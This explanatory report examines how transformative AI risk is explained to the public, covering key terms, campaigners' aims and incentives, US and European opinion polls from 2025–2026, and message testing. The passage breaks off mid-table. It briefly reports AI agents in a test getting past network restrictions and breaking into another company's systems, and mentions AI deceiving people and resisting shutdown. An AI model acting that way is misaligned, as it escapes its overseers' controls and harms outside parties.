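# Explaining transformative AI to the public: surveys, messages, media training and documentaries

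## What communicators are trying to explain, and to what end

Since about 2023, researchers, journalists, film-makers and campaigners have worked in earnest to explain to people outside the field that artificial intelligence may soon do much of the work of improving itself, may not do what its makers intend, and may endanger humanity. They have used open letters, surveys, advertisements, marches, online video and feature-length documentaries. Most of the evidence on what works comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026, and organisations with a position on AI produced much of it. Experts disagree about the underlying claims. Some prominent computer scientists consider human extinction a real possibility, while others think the subject distracts from harms that AI is already doing.

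### The terms

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society on at least the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky defined the term in 2016 in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), as a broader idea than superintelligence. His colleague Muehlhauser later reported in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect something much smaller. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that nobody has specified what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of.

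*Superintelligence* means AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Journalists often use a looser definition. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), for example, applies the word to any model that exceeds human-level intelligence. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* notes that President Trump has started using "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general. An American audience may therefore think the word refers to something that already exists.

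*Recursive self-improvement* means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe it as AI systems helping to build new models with little human involvement. That description suits the bill they are discussing, which would require AI companies to disclose such work and submit to audits of it, but it omits the feedback loop, which is the part that worries people.

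*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour. The definition doesn't require the intentions to be good, so a system that faithfully served a dictator would count as aligned.

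*Existential risk* means a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Because the term covers more than extinction, estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are not interchangeable. According to AP, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, gave a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams.

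A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in Common Dreams in November 2026 that superintelligence is arriving and that a good outcome is possible if the industry changes course. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist at the University of New Hampshire, replied in the same publication that superintelligence is not coming and that the danger lies in the people who control the technology. Explaining alignment would not persuade Prescod-Weinstein, who rejects the earlier claim that superintelligence is coming.

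### Informing, persuading and mobilising

Someone who talks to the public about AI risk may want people to understand it, agree about it, or act on it. Campaigners and researchers often don't distinguish between these aims, although a message that achieves one can fail badly at another.

Informing succeeds when people understand the claims and the disagreement about them. A fair test would ask them to explain the argument and the best reply to it in their own words, and someone who came away less worried could still pass. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this aim. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. The report recommends no specific policies and instead describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work,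 while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. But it was written for policymakers and runs to some 150 pages, and few lay people will read it.

Persuasion succeeds when people change their view. Researchers usually test this with a survey experiment, in which they show a message to a random half of the respondents and compare their answers with those of the other half. The test can show a large effect even when people have understood very little. *Superintelligent AI*, the front page of the campaign group ControlAI, opens with the claim that top experts put the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war, then goes straight to the remedy, a prohibition on developing superintelligence. A reader can trust the experts and agree with the remedy without learning why the experts are worried.

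Mobilising succeeds when people write to a representative, march, give money or change their vote. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, explains the reasoning behind this aim. It argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them, and that politicians fear voters mainly on issues that voters rank high. Researchers call that ranking *salience*.

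SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an independent essay, discusses the same gap between belief and action. In October 2025, a small majority of American adults told the pollster YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, yet most chatbot users in the survey found their chatbots helpful. This contrast is probably weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because giving up a chatbot would do almost nothing to lower the risk, and people can believe in a danger without seeing anything useful they could do about it.

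The aims can also conflict. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), of the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, make the fullest case for mobilising in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want the public to demand regulation. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced sustained action, so campaigners should talk about jobs and children. One of their examples is the suicide of a boy, Adam Raine, which the press linked to his conversations with a chatbot. They acknowledge that such a story leads people to believe these deaths are more common than they may be, but they still consider vivid stories of present harm relevant to raising salience, "regardless of how common they may be". Anyone trying to inform the public would have to add how common such deaths are, which would weaken the story's effect. And a parent could write to Congress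 about chatbots and children without having learned anything about recursive self-improvement or loss of control.

A November 2026 campaign shows a different trade-off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to end in catastrophe, made a cinema advertisement with the agency Don't Panic. In *rcc's Shortform*, rcc (2026), a pseudonymous member of the forum LessWrong, complained that neither the video nor its website defined superintelligence, and that the video gave no reason why it would threaten anyone. rcc pointed out that viewers already agree extinction is bad, but lack the link between extinction and what the advertisement asks them to oppose. Another member thought the advertisement was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies. Both could be right, because a prompt may be enough for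 viewers who already half believe the claim, while the film is close to meaningless for those who have never encountered it.

### The deficit model

Much public explanation of science assumes that people are sceptical or anxious because they lack facts, and that experts can fix this by supplying them. Researchers in science communication call this assumption the *deficit model*. The usual example is the Royal Society's 1985 report, *The Public Understanding of Science*, which urged scientists to explain their work more, partly in the expectation that people who understood science better would support it more.

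Later research undermined that expectation in two ways. Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident reached their hills. Government scientists first told the farmers that restrictions on selling sheep would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. The scientists had based their estimate on how caesium behaves in clay soils, and the hills were acidic peat. They had also not asked the farmers what they knew about their land and grazing, so the farmers had reasons for distrust that a leaflet on radioactivity could not remove. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, found that Americans with more scientific knowledge and skill with numbers were no more worried about climate change on average, but were more divided, with each side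 apparently using its skill to defend its own group's position.

In 2000 *Science and Society*, a report by a committee of the British House of Lords, called for dialogue in place of one-way instruction. Experts would also listen to the public, early enough for its questions and values to affect what happens. The change was partly practical, because lecturing had not restored trust, and partly a matter of principle, because technical experts cannot settle alone how much risk a society should accept for how much benefit.

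People explaining AI risk can make the same mistake. Trippenbach and colleagues reject the idea that a sound argument is enough to persuade the public, and cite election research from the 1940s onwards in which voters took their cues largely from people they knew. But they propose a better-chosen message, which is still some way from dialogue because the audience has no more say than before in what it hears about or what it should demand. Facts still matter. The public sometimes does lack simple knowledge about AI, as Muehlhauser's misled readers show, and a person cannot take part in a dialogue about superintelligence without knowing what the word means.

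### Who communicates, and what they stand to gain

Almost everyone who speaks to the public about transformative AI has something to gain from being believed. Audiences will ask about that, though it does not make the speakers wrong.

Researchers bring expertise and can gain funding, standing and influence over policy. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that building superintelligence is comparable to Russian roulette. He has argued for years that his field should change how it designs AI, and public alarm helps his case.

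When an AI laboratory issues a warning, it advertises the power of its products and may help itself shape the rules, but it also gives its opponents material. Wang's November post illustrates both effects. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, observed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that government should make it do so. Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the post by demanding a moratorium on data centres and a ban on superintelligence, neither of which Meta would have wanted.

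News organisations need readers, and some have political leanings. Common Dreams, for example, is a progressive outlet funded by donations. Film-makers need an audience and a distributor, which may have business interests beyond the film. TheWrap's *Neon Wishes ChatGPT a Happy Birthday Ahead of ‘Artificial’ Release* reports that Amazon dropped *Artificial*, Luca Guadagnino's drama about OpenAI, some months after signing a $50 billion partnership with OpenAI. The timing drew heavy criticism but does not prove a motive, and Neon, a smaller distributor, quickly picked up the film. Online creators depend on views, advertising and sponsorship, and a sponsor may be a group with a position on AI.

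Campaign groups want laws, members and donations, but they do not all warn of the same harms. ControlAI, MIRI and Pause AI warn of extinction. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, an invitation to a London march on 5 December 2026, lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, but not extinction.

Critics of the extinction claim have interests too. *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), from Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, reports that some argue talk of doom distracts from present harms and could produce rules that favour the largest companies over smaller rivals. Researchers and campaigners who work on present harms compete with extinction warnings for attention, and smaller developers would benefit from lighter rules. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls takeover fears overblown and thinks centralised control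 of AI is the biggest danger; he has since founded his own AI company.

### From one sentence to an election issue

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Hinton. According to the center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, the text was kept short because experts found it hard to voice their concerns about the most severe risks, and brevity might make this easier. The statement drew enormous press coverage, but Trippenbach and colleagues report that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low over the next two years.

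In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its thesis. Documentaries followed in 2026. In *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, Daniel Roher interviews AI executives, researchers and critics. The film came out early in the year (Democracy Now!, *The AI Doc*, 2026) and reached Netflix in September, according to a report from Brazil (Sousa, *Novo documentário da Netflix olha para o apocalipse da IA com otimismo*, 2026). Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* played at the Tribeca festival in June. Weitzman found it enlightening and anxiety-provoking (*'AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About' Review*, 2026).

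Events soon made the films out of date. In July AI agents in an internal OpenAI test got past network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* lists the incident among the causes of later protests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Within days, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher at one of the leading companies publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. Basu (2026), in *Washington's AI paralysis*, described a capital divided over whether to speed up AI development or slow it down, with federal regulation almost unimaginable that year. By the end of the month Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a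 bill to ban superintelligence, and six technology executives had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms. In an NBC exit poll that Lau and colleagues cite, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose for local reasons, so the result is not good evidence that the extinction warnings swayed voters. Street protests remained small. Yeni Şafak counted hundreds at Pause AI's London march that month, compared with just over 300 in February.

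In early December a new American group, Irreplaceable, launched a campaign costing at least a million dollars to halt all frontier AI development. AP reports that the campaign is modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, and that the group's director hopes a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good law. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues had given a reason to doubt the parallel, arguing that anti-nuclear campaigners could appeal to people who remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, while nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe. The July break-in gave campaigners a real event to point to, though it was far less severe than the bombing of a city.

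## Finding out what the public already believes

Communicators need to know what their audience already thinks before they choose a message. Polls on AI can report very different figures without contradicting one another, because their questions measure different things. In American surveys from 2026, 6 per cent of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, 27 per cent thought it likely to cause human extinction, and 73 per cent of adults were concerned that it could threaten human survival.

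It helps to distinguish five of these things. *Unprompted awareness* is the share of people who name AI as a danger when the question doesn't mention it. *Judged likelihood* is how probable people think a catastrophe is, and *worry* is how much it troubles them. *Salience*, as before, is how high they rank the issue. *Knowledge* is whether they understand what AI can do and why some researchers fear it. For example, a retired teacher might think there is a small chance of extinction and worry about it a good deal, but be unable to explain how AI would cause it and choose a candidate based on medicine prices instead.

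### Unprompted awareness

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to reduce existential risk by informing the public about it, has tracked awareness of AI as an extinction risk since December 2022. It asks Americans, without mentioning AI, to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years. Anyone who writes "AI", "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" is too vague to count. Each survey has 300 adult participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

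In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, 7 per cent named AI. The share rose to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent in the Observatory's 2026 update. The Observatory suspects that faster progress in AI and a summer of news about rogue AI agents caused the latest rise.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the last step, from 24 to 34 per cent. About 72 of the 300 participants named AI in December 2025, and about 102 did so in the update. For two random samples of this size, the standard error of the difference is the square root of (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.34 × 0.66) ÷ 300, or about 3.7 percentage points. A 95 per cent interval extends roughly twice that far on either side of the 10-point rise, from about 3 points to about 17, so the true rise could be small or very large. The same calculation for the step from 12 to 15 per cent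 gives an interval that includes zero, so awareness may not have changed between April 2023 and April 2024. The overall rise from 7 to 34 per cent is far too large to be due to chance.

The interval assumes random samples, but people sign themselves up to Prolific, and they probably spend more time online and hear more about AI than the average American. The 34 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for the country. The Observatory itself attaches little meaning to the number alone, partly because some participants did not take all the questions seriously. The trend is more informative because the Observatory recruited people the same way each time, so much of the bias should cancel out unless Prolific's users have changed.

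"Awareness" is also too broad a label, because the question measures how often AI comes to mind as one of the three most likely causes. Someone who knows the argument well but thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are more likely counts as unaware, while someone who half remembers *The Terminator* and writes "robots" counts as aware.

A closed list gives a rough check. In August 2025, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) showed 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and let them pick up to three. Sixteen per cent chose robots or AI, well behind nuclear war (55 per cent) and climate change (34 per cent), and also behind a pandemic and an asteroid. Naming AI in the question might raise its figure, but the list named the other causes too. Three per cent chose a zombie apocalypse and 2 per cent an alien invasion, which gives some idea of how many answers were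 jokes or careless. Awareness outside Prolific may well have been lower than the 24 per cent the Observatory found four months later, though the two questions differ too much to settle this.

### Judged likelihood and worry

Most national polls name AI and then ask how dangerous it is. The lowest prominent figure for extinction comes from the American magazine The Argument, whose director of political data discusses it with colleagues in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). The highest is in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A survey by the London firm Public First for Politico falls between them, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports its answer scale.

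Three other polls from the same autumn asked related questions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked about worry over AI models acting on their own. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist, asked about the seriousness of AI's risks in general. ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked about extinction alongside several other dangers. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* carries ABC's report. The table gives each question as its publisher described it.

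| Poll | Date in 2026 and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument (Jain) | 29 May–3 June; 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico/Public First (The Express Tribune) | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate |
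| CBS/YouGov (CBS News) | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most people worry |
| Economist/YouGov (YouGov) | 18–21 September; US adults | How serious the risks of AI are | "Very serious" for 29% of Republicans, 45% of independents and 53% of Democrats |
| Quinnipiac (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Released 30 September; US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
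| ABC/Post/Ipsos (The Pulse of NH) | October; more than 2,500 adults | The risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% high risk |

The CBS and Economist questions are not about extinction, so their results should not be used to show how many people expect it. A respondent could be thinking of an AI model that harms people by crashing a hospital's computers, or could call AI's risks very serious while thinking only of jobs.

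The other four range from 27 to 73 per cent, and differences in wording could produce most of that range even if people's beliefs were the same in every poll. Someone who thinks AI has a one-in-ten chance of wiping out humanity would probably tell The Argument that extinction is not likely. The same person would tell Quinnipiac that they are concerned, and would probably tell Politico's pollster that the risk is moderate or significant. They would then count towards Quinnipiac's and Politico's headline figures but not The Argument's.

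Poll results also depend on which answers the pollster adds together. Politico's "about two-thirds" is 63 per cent, including 26 points from people who chose "moderate". Without them the figure is 37 per cent, and "almost certain" alone gets 17. Quinnipiac's 73 per cent falls to 38 if only the very concerned count. iDNES.cz, a Czech news site that reported the ABC poll from The Washington Post, describes that poll's "high risk" answers as "high or very high", so the poll had already left out the milder replies. The stronger answers alone are much closer together: 27 per cent in The Argument, 33 in ABC, 37 in Politico and 38 in Quinnipiac. Roughly a third of Americans seem to take extinction from AI seriously, and another quarter to a third will acknowledge some danger if the question offers a mild answer.

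Small details of a question matter too. Quinnipiac asked only whether respondents were concerned that future systems *could potentially threaten* human survival, which is easy to agree with. Politico's phrase "destroy humanity" might suggest the collapse of civilisation to some people and the death of everyone to others. ABC listed extinction alongside AI hacking secure computer systems (73 per cent saw a high risk), the loss of many jobs (65 per cent), people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62 per cent) and greater economic inequality (54 per cent). Extinction may look remote beside dangers that people already read about in the news.

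Another YouGov survey did not mention AI. It found that 41 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race, and 45 per cent were not. The missing name is at most part of the reason that this is well below Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* end humanity, which is a stronger claim than Quinnipiac's *could potentially threaten*. About 14 per cent of YouGov's respondents took neither side, compared with about 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's, and a poll that makes it easy to answer "unsure" will find fewer people who are concerned.

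Timing explains less of the variation between polls. The Argument's poll came before the public warnings and resignations of September and ABC's came after them, but their results are only six points apart. The polls from September and October alone range from 33 to 73 per cent. The small majority in YouGov's poll on AI destroying humanity dates from October 2025, well before those warnings and resignations.

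Even worry is milder than these headlines suggest. When YouGov asked 1,099 adult citizens in the spring of 2026 to pick the words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent picked "cautious" and 47 per cent "concerned". Only 23 per cent picked "scared", the same share as "hopeful". People who tell a pollster they are concerned about human survival may mean little more than that someone should be monitoring AI.

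People who fear that AI threatens human survival may be thinking of a different danger from the one that alignment researchers describe. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent of people were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. CBS found the same order. Many of those who fear for human survival presumably picture a terrorist or a hostile government with a powerful tool, so a speaker can't assume that a worried audience is already thinking about AI systems escaping human control.

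### Support for slowing down

Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to wording. When Politico asked respondents to choose between two statements, 48 per cent said that AI is good enough and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Presumably, many people who choose a pause over carrying on would choose something milder if it were offered.

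The highest support for a pause comes from a survey whose sponsor has a stake in the issue. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports interviews with 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. But respondents rated each policy separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, and regulating AI like ordinary software was among the three most popular approaches. Most respondents approved of caution in general, and a campaigner who cites only the pause figure makes their view sound more definite than it was.

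Some findings have margins so wide that a different wording would be unlikely to reverse them. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9 per cent were opposed. A September poll by Reuters and Ipsos, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 55 per cent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 per cent a bad thing. In the same poll, 73 per cent thought it more important for the United States to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of the rest of the world.

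In a Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent of Americans said they had not much trust, or none at all, in the people who run AI companies. Yet about half of the respondents to a Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of humanity's destruction mean it, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Many people evidently believe these leaders are sincere without trusting them, which matters when a communicator decides whether to quote a chief executive.

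### Salience

In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 per cent of voters expected extinction and left AI out of their top two. That leaves about 2 per cent who expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two, or about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, compared with 6 per cent of all voters. These figures are rough because of rounding, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were apparently hardly more likely than voters as a whole to rank it among their top two issues.

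The title of Jain's piece goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Voters could list only two issues, so one who ranks AI third, behind prices and health care, looks the same as one who never thinks about it. A voter who fears that AI will take their job may list the economy instead. And voters have little reason to rank an issue high if they see no difference between the candidates on it, however dangerous they think it is.

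The main reason is probably the one that Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs give, which is that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. The spring YouGov survey supports them. Sixty-one per cent expected AI to affect society a lot, but only 19 per cent expected it to affect their own life a lot. Sixty-four per cent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 36 per cent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job or having their pay or hours cut. ABC found a similar but smaller gap, with 57 per cent calling AI bad for society and 49 per cent calling it bad for them personally.

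Some of the 27 per cent may also hold the belief only weakly. Respondents can call extinction likely without any consequence to themselves, and many had perhaps never considered the question before the pollster asked. A belief formed in a few seconds would probably concern them less than everyday worries such as paying the rent.

Salience can rise quickly, though. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights across the United States, would be unpopular. How badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in 2022. In Jain's own data, voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but did not oppose one in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. He sees this as a hint of the same process. Yank-Jacobs worries that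 it will take a crisis to make AI a higher priority for the public.

November's exit poll and The Argument's poll used different questions, so the exit poll's high figure for AI and data centres doesn't prove that salience had already jumped. Exit poll voters were asked whether that specific subject mattered, while The Argument had respondents pick two issues from among all of them. Some of the difference surely also reflects the months between the polls. To measure whether it has raised salience, a campaign would need to ask the same ranking question before and after.

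### Change during 2026

Few polls repeat a question about AI often enough to show a trend. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes how rare such data are and relies on two recurring YouGov questions, one about automation at work and one about whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Comparing different polls from different months is no substitute, because differences in wording can affect the answers more than the time between the polls.

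The best evidence for 2026 is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The centre, at the University of Pennsylvania, uses a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random instead of volunteering, so a margin of error can be properly calculated. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the centre could measure how much individuals' views had changed, as well as compare the two samples.

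Over four months, the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent, an increase of 11.8 points (95 per cent interval 6.9 to 16.6). Comparing the same individuals gave almost the same result. Expectations of AI itself barely changed. The share who thought it would be bad for the United States over the next ten years went from 42 to 39 per cent, well within the range of chance. The share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65 to 68 per cent, which could also be chance.

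Although the averages were stable, individual answers changed a good deal. The correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. Some of this movement is ordinary survey noise, such as a tired respondent choosing "somewhat" one month and "very" another, and some probably reflects unsettled opinions. This is mildly encouraging for communicators because unsettled opinions are easier to change, but a change one message produces may be just as easy to undo.

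The Annenberg surveys included no question about extinction, and the second one ended on 19 July, before the resignations and warnings of September. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) covers the later period with a different question. It found that 55 per cent of adults in March, and 53 per cent by the end of September, thought that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. So people's expectations for their own lives appear not to have changed over a summer of alarming news.

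Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who think AI is having a negative effect on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if August's was about the same size, the three-point difference is within sampling error. The change is clearer over a longer period. Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, found that the share who say AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026, after two years of improving attitudes, and that views worsened most among young adults.

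These trends are compatible with the steep rise in the Observatory's series, because people can hear about a danger without expecting harm from it. In the Reuters poll, 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. News that widely followed could easily lead more people to think of AI as a way the world might end, without changing their view of the chatbot on their phone.

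### Europe and Canada

Public First put Politico's questions to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries on the same days in September, so the results can be compared without the usual problem of different wordings. According to the Ukrainian report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (IRTAFAX, 2026), between 55 and 65 per cent of respondents in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22 and 33 per cent thought the risk very low or non-existent. The Romanian report *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* (Digi24) adds that the share who saw at least a moderate risk was close to two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada.

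Seventeen per cent of Americans called humanity's destruction almost certain, compared with an average of 12 per cent across the six countries. The countries hardly differ on what to do. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent in Britain, and support for continuing from 31 to 40 per cent. A message that relies on the public already favouring caution could probably work on both sides of the Atlantic, but it is less clear that one about American companies or an American election could.

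The poll covers only six large, rich Western countries, so it does not represent world opinion. It was also taken while warnings from Silicon Valley were leading the news. The Seismic Foundation ran its five-country survey in June 2025, before the rogue agents and the resignations, so comparing the two does not establish a trend.

### What people know

National polls ask how people feel about AI, what they expect and want from it, and sometimes how well they think they understand it. They have hardly tested whether people can say what alignment or recursive self-improvement means. In an August 2025 YouGov poll, which did not ask people to demonstrate their understanding, 62 per cent of Americans said they understood a great deal or a fair amount about what AI is, and 55 per cent said the same of the issues surrounding it.

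Testing people measures their knowledge of AI better than asking them to rate it themselves. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a list of 16 capabilities and asked which of them AI already has. Some were ordinary, such as recommending films, and a few were beyond AI, such as experiencing genuine emotions. Twenty-four per cent got at least 12 right, 61 per cent got between 8 and 11, and 15 per cent got 7 or fewer. People who called themselves advanced or expert users tended to hold similar views to the lowest scorers. Both groups supported regulation but were more willing than other respondents to let technology companies take part in decisions.

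Two of the 16 items are closely related to alignment. Just under half of respondents correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid being shut down. These behaviours are central to the case that researchers make, so an explainer can't assume that people already know about them. Even people who know that a system has resisted shutdown in a test may not know why a system might do so, and an explanation of alignment has to tell them.

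High scorers on the quiz were also more likely than low scorers to consider possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI (79 per cent against 48 per cent). This seems to show that knowing more about AI makes people more worried, which would suit the sponsor, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, people who already distrust AI are more likely to believe that it can deceive people, and the quiz marks that answer as correct, so the score may partly measure distrust. Second, low scorers were also less likely to consider curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI (68 per cent against 91 per cent). They may simply have been less interested in the subject and given fewer firm answers to everything.

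The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) tested a narrower piece of knowledge, whether people realise that AI can make things up. Seventy-four per cent knew that an answer can be wrong even when the AI gives it definitively, and 68 per cent knew that a system with internet access can still invent things, but only 47 per cent had heard people say that AI can "hallucinate" or make things up. Many people had evidently learned the fact without the vocabulary, often from experience, since 53 per cent reported encountering such errors. The same may hold for more abstract ideas, as someone who has never heard the word "alignment" may still know what it is like to give an instruction and get something else.

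Recursive self-improvement is probably less familiar. In the spring of 2026 YouGov asked people to compare AI with professionals at various tasks, both today and in ten years. Twenty-six per cent thought AI was already better at scientific research, and 28 per cent thought it would be in ten years. The figures for creating software were 34 and 37 per cent. Anyone who expected AI to take over its own development should expect enormous changes in research and software, but almost nobody's answers seem to reflect that. Expectations rose more for diagnosing illness (from 22 to 31 per cent) and driving cars (from 14 to 22 per cent). People clicking through two long grids may repeat their answers, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that most Americans expect AI in 2036 to be much like the AI they know.

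Telling people about the feedback loop once does not seem to be enough. Before asking respondents about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told them that it could improve its own capabilities and that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks. Few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. They may have disagreed with the description or not taken it in, and the survey had no question to distinguish between these explanations.

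Such questions are not hard to write. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked Americans which countries have nuclear weapons. Seventy-seven per cent correctly picked the United States, 45 per cent Israel and 33 per cent France. A comparable question on AI might ask which of four statements describes an alignment failure, with a malicious user and a power cut among the wrong answers. Studies that test arguments, such as the one by the research group AI Impacts, instead measure whether a reason persuades people once they have read it.

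Until pollsters ask, communicators will have to find out for themselves, and interviews suit this better than a poll. In the 1990s, risk researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method for this called the mental models approach. They write down how experts explain a hazard, ask a few dozen lay people to explain it in their own words, and compare the two accounts. They then use a survey to find out how common each belief is. When they did this for climate change, they found that many people confused it with the hole in the ozone layer and so thought that giving up aerosol sprays would help. Asking people how worried they were would not have uncovered that. For AI, the interviewer could ask people who call extinction likely to describe, step by step, how they think it would happen.

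## Choosing a message: what the tests show

Several organisations have tested messages about AI. In the tests that compare themes, messages about human extinction do worse than messages about jobs, children or the environment. This is weaker evidence than campaigners tend to claim, because most of the tests ask people which message they find compelling, and people can call an argument compelling without changing what they believe or do.

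### Ranking messages against each other

Trippenbach and colleagues use the Seismic Foundation's test, from October 2025, to argue against extinction messages. In the test, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Using a method called *MaxDiff* (maximum difference scaling), each respondent picked the most and least compelling message from each of 15 random sets of four.

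The message about jobs came first and the one about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, while respondents tended to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk scored lowest overall. According to the paper's abstract, it came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

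The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is the number of times people pick it as most compelling minus the number of times they pick it as least compelling, all divided by the number of times they see it. In a made-up example, 100 people each see the same four messages once.

| Message | Picked as most compelling | Picked as least compelling | Score |
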